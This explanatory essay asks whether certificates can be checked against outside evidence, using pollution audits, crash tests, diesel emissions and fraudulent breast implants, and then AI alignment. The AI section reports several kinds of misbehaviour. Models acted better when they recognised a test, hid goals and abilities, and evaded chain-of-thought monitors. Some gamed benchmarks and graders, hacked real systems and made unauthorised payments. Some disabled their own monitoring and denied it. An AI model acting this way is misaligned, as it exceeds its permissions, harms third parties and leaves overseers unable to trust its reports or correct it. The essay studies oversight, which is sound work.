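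Near the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 73% of these plants had airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and that only 7% exceeded it. The back-checks put 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had simply cleaned up as much as they had to, the back-checks would also have bunched just under the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so auditors were apparently writing down numbers slightly below the limit because it was cheaper than measuring.

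Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Some misreporting remained under the new system: auditors placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 14% there.

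About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at nearly all the plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

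The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found one above ten times the limit. In the earlier model of a firm with two kinds of effort, an accurate reading raises the expected penalty, k, only if an authority will act on it. More accurate readings therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to pollute less.

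Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses, because every reformed plant got all four. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

The colleges used the same method as the auditors, so they could expose false readings but not flaws in the method itself. If a plant had discharged its worst waste through a pipe that nobody sampled, both would have missed it.

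### The side of the car nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates new cars by crashing them. Its ratings have no legal force, but carmakers advertise good ones. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. This crash largely bypasses the structure that normally absorbs the impact. Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had strengthened 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

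To find out whether passengers had benefited too, researchers at IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings the SUVs would have earned.

| Passenger-side result | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

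The passenger-side crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the same crash on the driver's side, and the door came open. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked visibly different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or different metal only where IIHS tested, which an inspector could not have seen by looking.

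None of this was fraud, and IIHS had even encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly. Cars are also a little lopsided because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. But a spot check suggests that testing explains much of the difference. IIHS put the RAV4 and the CR-V through the passenger-side version of an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already run the older test on that side, but only IIHS ran the newer one. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 was sound on both sides in the older test.

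IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and soon required a decent result for its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating (*10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*), as did five of seven small SUVs the following spring (FenderBender, 2018). By March 2023, virtually every car tested earned a good rating on both sides (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023).

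That study also examined whether the driver-side rating predicts driver survival. In frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustment for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. For cars rated acceptable, the risk was 11% lower than for those rated poor, so moving from acceptable to good may add little. Crash records don't identify the exact type of collision, and the benefit is probably larger in crashes like the one tested. There is no matching figure for passengers.

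### Diesel exhaust on the road

When independent measurements of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases from engines, had no legal consequences in Europe, they did not keep diesel cars' emissions on the road in line with the limits. The EU cut its limit for diesel cars in stages from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80, but approved cars based on a laboratory test. According to TU Dresden (2025), roadside instruments showed that NOx from new generations of diesel cars rose for a long time while the limits were tightening.

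ICCT (2014) reported that 15 diesel cars built for the 80-milligram NOx limit emitted 7.1 times that limit on average in on-road tests. The best car met the limit and the worst exceeded it 25-fold, although both used the same kind of exhaust treatment. Carmakers therefore had the technology to comply on the road. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own science service, had been finding excess NOx in its tests since 2012, but neither its results nor ICCT's could stop a car from getting approval.

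From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on public roads with a portable measuring device. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) compares 117 petrol and diesel cars that the centre drove on the road. Most diesels from before the change emitted far more than the laboratory limits allowed, in some cases several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the on-road limits.

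The Joint Research Centre helped to develop the on-road test, so independent confirmation is useful. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, followed cars around Slovenia in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and sampled their exhaust plumes, typically for a minute or two. They found that median NOx from diesel cars fell by 86% between the last models approved without the on-road test and those approved with it. The basic limit was 80 milligrams before and after, so a stricter limit can't explain the fall. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 and a new laboratory test may have contributed.

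Soot fell just as sharply without any on-road test. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues found an 88% drop in black carbon, the main component of soot, when an earlier tightening of the rules forced diesel cars to carry particle filters. A filter traps soot both in the laboratory and on the road, whereas engine software can turn down NOx treatment when it is inconvenient. An independent measurement seems to matter most where a firm can easily pass the official test without producing the intended result, as the model would predict. The 2017 reform brought a better laboratory test for carbon dioxide but no binding limit on the road, and the official figures have again diverged from emissions in real driving.

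Part of the NOx gap remained, and some of the remainder was legal. DieselNet's guide to emission rules, *EU: Cars and Light Trucks*, explains that the EU let cars emit up to a set multiple of the limit on the road, to allow for error in the portable devices. The multiple began at 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later fell to 1.43 and then 1.1, or 88 milligrams. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce these multiples on its own, though it did not question the technical need for them.

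The on-road test also leaves out extreme conditions. Concawe (2020), the oil industry's research body, warned that very fast driving, slow congested traffic or cold weather might still challenge cars that pass it. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow in 2021 found that most diesel cars built under the new rules still emitted too much, despite a large improvement. Results elsewhere are better. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside readings from Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Switzerland, and found that the newest diesels typically emitted so little NOx that the instruments could barely distinguish it from background noise.

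### What certificates for procedures change

In all of these cases, somebody measured the thing the law or the rating was about. EN 18286 differs because it is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. A certifier reads the firm's documents, interviews staff and checks that they follow the firm's own procedures. Duflo and colleagues point out that ISO 14001 also lets the audited firm choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat did.

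*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with companies that hadn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Certification was therefore associated with real differences between firms, but the study did not measure whether their products got better, which a customer might take an ISO 9001 certificate to mean.

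In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001 certification at more than 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for each plant's earlier emissions and compliance record. The emissions data came from a public register to which plants report their own releases. After Gujarat, such self-reported data is hard to trust fully, although American plants had less obvious reasons to misreport and no paid auditor to do it for them.

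Neither study assigned certificates at random. Well-run firms may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to do well afterwards, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Still, the results are evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that management systems produce only paperwork. Because the results are averages, they are of little help in judging whether a particular certified firm sells a safe product.

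### Breast implants from a certified factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had permission to sell breast implants filled with medical silicone. For years it filled them with industrial silicone instead, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The implants carried the CE mark throughout. A French court later convicted PIP's founder and several former managers of fraud.

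PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had to audit the company's quality system, examine the product's design and keep the manufacturer under surveillance. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP could prepare for them. The company's documents described the approved silicone. In 2010, after surgeons had noticed too many ruptures, the French authorities discovered that PIP was using a different silicone.

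Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 (press release on *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, European Court of Justice, 2017). She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked the delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not buying the approved material.

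The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. It had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But a body that never examines devices is unlikely to find such evidence.

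PIP was a fraud, and a dishonest firm can deceive most inspectors for a while, but a laboratory could easily have measured the property in question by analysing the gel from one implant. Legislators drew this lesson, and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act is looser, since a notified body that is required to audit a provider's quality system "may" also carry out additional tests of the AI system but does not have to.

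### What the successful checks have in common

The checks that worked were hard for a firm to prepare for and did not depend on its goodwill.

| Check | Could the firm prepare for it? | Who paid? | What could it contradict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks in Gujarat | No, the visits were random and unannounced | A central fund | The auditor's reading |
| Passenger-side trial in 2016 | No, carmakers expected tests on the other side | IIHS | The impression that a good rating covered the whole car |
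| Following cars in Slovenia | No, the sampling needed no cooperation from drivers or carmakers | The researchers' project funds | The laboratory approval |
| Quality audits at PIP | Yes, the visits were announced | The manufacturer | The firm's account of its own procedures |

A test's content can be kept unpredictable, as well as its date. IIHS used to test the strength of car roofs on one side, chosen at random. Kelsey Mays, an editor at the car-sales site Cars.com, explained that this led manufacturers to reinforce both sides. The method was public, so engineers knew what to design for, but they couldn't save money by reinforcing only the side that would be tested. An AI standard with a public method and secret test data would work similarly.

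Regulators could adopt random timing and independent payment for AI audits now, because neither depends on being able to measure the property the law requires. An inspector can arrive unannounced to read a risk file, and a central fund can pay her. At PIP, a surprise visit to the accounts department might have been enough to expose the fraud. These safeguards make it harder for a firm to stage an inspection or buy a favourable report.

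Assessors can also keep test questions secret, which doesn't require a second way to measure the property, but this won't help them find out if the questions measure the wrong thing.

Testing whether a certificate is right about the property itself always requires an instrument. So does paying bonuses for accuracy, which in Gujarat depended on a second reading of the same pollutant. Without these back-checks, the researchers could still have assigned auditors at random, paid them from a fund and seen reported pollution rise, but they could not have known how far the new figures still were from the truth.

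Repeating a measurement, as in Gujarat, catches fraud, but detecting tuning or neglect requires a different test, such as one on the road or on the other side of the car. A regulator who doesn't know which of these problems she has would benefit from using more than one kind of check.

### When the second measure becomes a target

The 2016 passenger-side trial was so revealing partly because manufacturers had no reason to prepare for it, but that advantage disappeared almost at once. Becky Mueller, who led the trial, thought its publication had alerted the industry to a coming test. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports her saying that many of the first cars rated had better passenger airbags which "appear to be designed to do well in our test".

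This is what IIHS wanted, provided that airbags that do well in the test also protect people in real crashes. Carmakers now design for the on-road NOx test too. It works better than the old laboratory test because traffic, weather and hills vary from one trip to the next, and the cheapest way to pass is usually to build an exhaust system that controls NOx across all those conditions. Firms can still save money by controlling emissions less in conditions outside the test's permitted range.

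IIHS deals with this by changing its tests. In 2022 it added a back-seat dummy to its oldest crash test, which for decades had measured only how well the driver fared (IIHS, 2025). Two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. In January 2026 it reported that only four of the first 18 small SUVs did well in a new test for neck injuries (IIHS, *News releases*, 2026). It also retires tests, including the one for roofs.

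Each new test has revealed weaknesses in cars that scored well on earlier ones. IIHS chooses what to test next by studying which crashes still kill and injure people in highly rated cars. A harmonised standard changes much more slowly, and the committee revising it would need a comparable record of harm to know which clauses were no longer effective.

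## Can alignment be checked apart from the tests that would certify it?

An alignment certificate would need to be checked against evidence from outside its tests, as car safety ratings can be checked against crash records. Suppose a standard treated a shopping agent as aligned once it had passed 200 scripted purchases. An inspector who suspected the agent of steering customers towards the shop's own brand would need evidence beyond those purchases. AI developers and outside researchers have built several tools she might use, though mostly for their own research.

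### Models that recognise a test

She could start with a different behavioural test. In such a test, researchers put a model in invented situations where it has a chance to lie, cheat or exceed its permissions, and count how often it does so. Situations unlike the 200 purchases can contradict the official result, unless the model recognises both tests and behaves well in both. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the laboratory, but a language model may learn the signs of a test without anyone at the firm intending it.

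In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. They taught it written principles against such actions and trained it to reason about those principles before acting. Across a wide range of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning also mentioned tests more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the model more inclined to suspect a test, and more common when they made it less inclined. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model's awareness that it was being tested.

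Suppose the shopping agent steers customers in 10% of real purchases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the scripted purchases, the test will show steering in 6% of the scripted purchases. If a later version recognises 90%, that figure will fall to 1%, even though the agent still steers customers in 10% of real purchases.

Recent models seem more aware of tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that test awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figure as 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Counting only the cases where a model mentions a test would understate the figure, because Anthropic found with the earlier Mythos 5 that such awareness is "not always verbalized".

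The 43% is hard to interpret. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, in which case the scores would overstate its alignment. It might also treat the situation as fictional and act in ways it would not with real people, in which case the scores would understate it.

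*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a tentative estimate for the sister model Fable 5.2, based on a few days' work. In a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a test of behaviour. The same change barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. Across all such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice thinks it takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Anyone who saw only the trap results would probably think the model much more honest than it is.

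### Planting the flaw

When an auditor reports that a model has no hidden aim, readers can't tell from the report whether she searched well enough to find one. Researchers can test auditors by building a model with a hidden aim and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the aim, they can check the auditors' answers.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave four teams three days to work out what was wrong with a model. Its researchers had trained the model to seek high ratings from the automated scorer used in training, including by exploiting the scorer's quirks, and to conceal that aim. One supposed quirk was that the scorer gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could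 only send the model messages, as a customer could, and did not find it.

An inspector who buys the shopping agent and tries it out has only a customer's access, as the fourth team did. Four teams are too few to estimate how often she would fail, but the result is a good reason to give authorities more access than customers have.

Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately perform below their ability. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which hid what they could do, and another group could not reliably identify those. Further training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who relied on it would raise false alarms. Hiding an ability is a different fault from pursuing the wrong goal, though a regulator would want to detect both.

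Exercises like these can show that an audit method doesn't work, which could keep a regulator from relying on it for years, but they can't show that a particular model on sale is aligned. Accidental flaws may be harder or easier to find than planted ones, and nobody has a large enough collection of accidental flaws to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws a suitably modest conclusion from the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, calling unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "somewhat unlikely".

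### Reading a model's internal states

The three successful teams had access to the model's internal computations, which behavioural tests don't measure. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step before it produces each word. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with particular ideas, such as deception or a test. They can watch for a pattern while the model works, or suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently.

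The 43% for Mythos 5.2 came from a method of this kind. An investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected test awareness to something the model did.

Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, takes fewer resources but seems to be getting less dependable. OpenAI reports in its material on GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when OpenAI had instructed them to try. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

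Readings of a model's internal states can contradict its account of itself. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If the shopping agent spends a customer's rent on garden furniture, the seller may claim that the agent misread an instruction. A similar reading would let an authority answer that claim, which would be hard to do from the agent's behaviour alone.

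The readings still need interpretation. To learn which pattern stands for "this is a test", researchers must start with examples they have already labelled as tests, so any mistake in the labels carries over into the readings. Early thermometers had a similar problem, and physicists made progress by comparing different kinds. A comparable method exists for test awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness inside an earlier Mythos model and then studied the effect of suppressing it. If a model misbehaves more with the pattern suppressed, its ordinary test scores were too good. The result is only suggestive, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others, but it would supply the direction and size of the effect, which cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2.

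Reading a model's internal states requires access to its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the leading companies do not publish the weights of their best models. An inspector would therefore need the firm's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

### When the tests leaked into the real world

Some of the most revealing evidence of 2026 came from accidents in which models turned out to be able to reach the real internet while developers were training them or testing their hacking skills. These exercises worked a little like the surprise crash test on the passenger's side of a car, because they were not meant to measure alignment.

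The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because this was a hacking task with the safeguards removed, the rate doesn't indicate how often the model oversteps in office work.

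Four other incidents came from evaluations in which the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. It found the fourth only in August, about seven months after it happened in January, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

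These accidents contradicted the official tests. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. The testers' misconfiguration had misinformed Claude, but Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library, which is hard to attribute to their mistake alone.

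In October, OpenAI added four incidents to a public list it had started after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. This brought the total to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). All four happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In another, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, though its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical.

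An automated grader scoring that model's work marked some of the responses correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks the Hugging Face hack may have had similar causes. If a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat, and further training makes such cheats more likely. Goodhart's law therefore applies within the developer's own training, long before any standard or presumption of conformity is involved.

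Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October covered unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip.

These delays are short compared with the years that Arconic's failed fire test stayed in its files, but developers replace their models every few months, so a developer may already be selling the next one by the time it finds a fault in its logs.

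Logs also have gaps. The published cases are only those that somebody recognised as misconduct, and the total is uncertain. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by 26 September, although one incident can affect several organisations. A shopping agent that quietly steered purchases would leave a record that looked ordinary. An agent may also interfere with the record itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and says one of the agents then denied it.

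### What experts can judge

If no test settles whether a model is aligned, an authority might ask a panel of experts whether the developer's case for it is convincing. It would then matter how much these experts agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to measuring this, though its participants judged proposals for safety research, not finished models.

Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion, and 68% among the revised preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

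Even in the fairly clear cases that last figure covers, experts would disagree about nearly one pair in four. The figure is also an indirect estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Where one had, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can resolve, and others from different views about whether a technique would work.

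AI models did worse. The best, Fable 5, matched the experts' preference in 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities. Baig and colleagues are more hopeful, because Fable 5 reached 69% on proposals that answered different questions.

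Experts can contradict a certificate when a test is obviously poor or an argument has a gap. But agreement among experts makes a judgement reliable, not necessarily valid, since they may all have read the same papers and overlooked the same problems.

### Whether better scores carry over

Developers also want to know whether a model that scores better is better aligned. An August 2026 experiment was unusually well suited to answering this because its designers had held back some of the tests.

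In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten well-known failures in small open models, including deception, giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, without seeing the test questions.

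The researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed on each benchmark, then combined the results with a geometric mean. This made it hard for an agent to do well by concentrating on one test. For example, a method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The best methods' combined scores ranged from 26% for giving way to users to 96% for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule.

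The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents had never seen, where the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. Most of the improvement also showed up in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The Petri results are more persuasive than the benchmark results because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which methods to take further. But when an agent optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

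Given that contrast, a committee writing an AI standard could require several tests that approach the same failure in different ways, demand progress on all of them, and keep another test secret. If it uses a single public benchmark, it should expect results like those the agents produced when they had only one.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned step to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might have escaped it.

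One further trial is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training. This time, however, the agent was optimising its score on Petri, which had been an outside check in the main experiment, and Petri also supplied the final figures. The researchers sensibly rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests, but the 65% is not evidence that the gains carried over to anything else.

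Anthropic reports that in an earlier experiment, nine Claude agents worked on a problem in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one, and reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. The score was genuine, but it came from small models on one kind of data. The winning method then brought no statistically significant improvement in one of Anthropic's production models, according to gentic.news (2026).

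### What has an outside check today

The inspector would find usable evidence for some aspects of alignment.

| Aspect of alignment | Evidence from outside the certifying test | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to permissions | Logs, and reports from organisations that a model has affected | Misconduct that leaves an ordinary-looking record, or that nobody finds for months |
| Familiar failures, such as giving way to users | Benchmarks the developer has not seen, and simulated conversations | Behaviour that appears only when the model does not suspect a test |
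| Hidden objectives | Audit methods that have found planted ones, if auditors can see inside the model | Objectives unlike any that researchers have planted |
| Soundness of a developer's safety argument | Expert panels | Mistakes that most experts share |

Her suspicion about steering falls between the first two rows. Sales records might show that the agent chose the shop's brand more often than an unbiased adviser would have. But she would first have to get the seller to agree on what an unbiased adviser would choose.

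On a hopeful reading, outside checks on alignment already work, though slowly and imperfectly. Accidents contradicted Anthropic's published assessment within months, and the company changed it. Researchers can plant flaws to see which audit methods fail, and can examine a model's internals for awareness that it does not mention. Better scores on several varied tests have also carried over to tests that nobody was optimising. Each check has faults, but not all the same ones, so disagreements between checks can reveal them.

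One reason to doubt that alignment can be checked apart from the certifying tests is that developers hold the logs and weights and decide what outsiders see. When METR's reviewers examined part of Anthropic's August risk report, they had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. AI models also do a growing share of the checking. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more broadly that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for a model's safety even if no AI were trying to sabotage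 the work.

Independent checks of alignment seem more feasible for conduct that leaves a trace, and better access for outsiders would strengthen them. They are much less convincing for what a model would do in circumstances it has not yet met, such as having far more authority or knowing that nobody could stop it. There are no logs of such situations, and any simulation of them is a test that the model might recognise. Anthropic judges unknown misalignment of the most serious kind "very unlikely" in the models it covers, based on its experience with earlier models and adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its own alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. This may well be the best argument anyone can make at present, but an authority that disagreed would have no measurement to disprove it.
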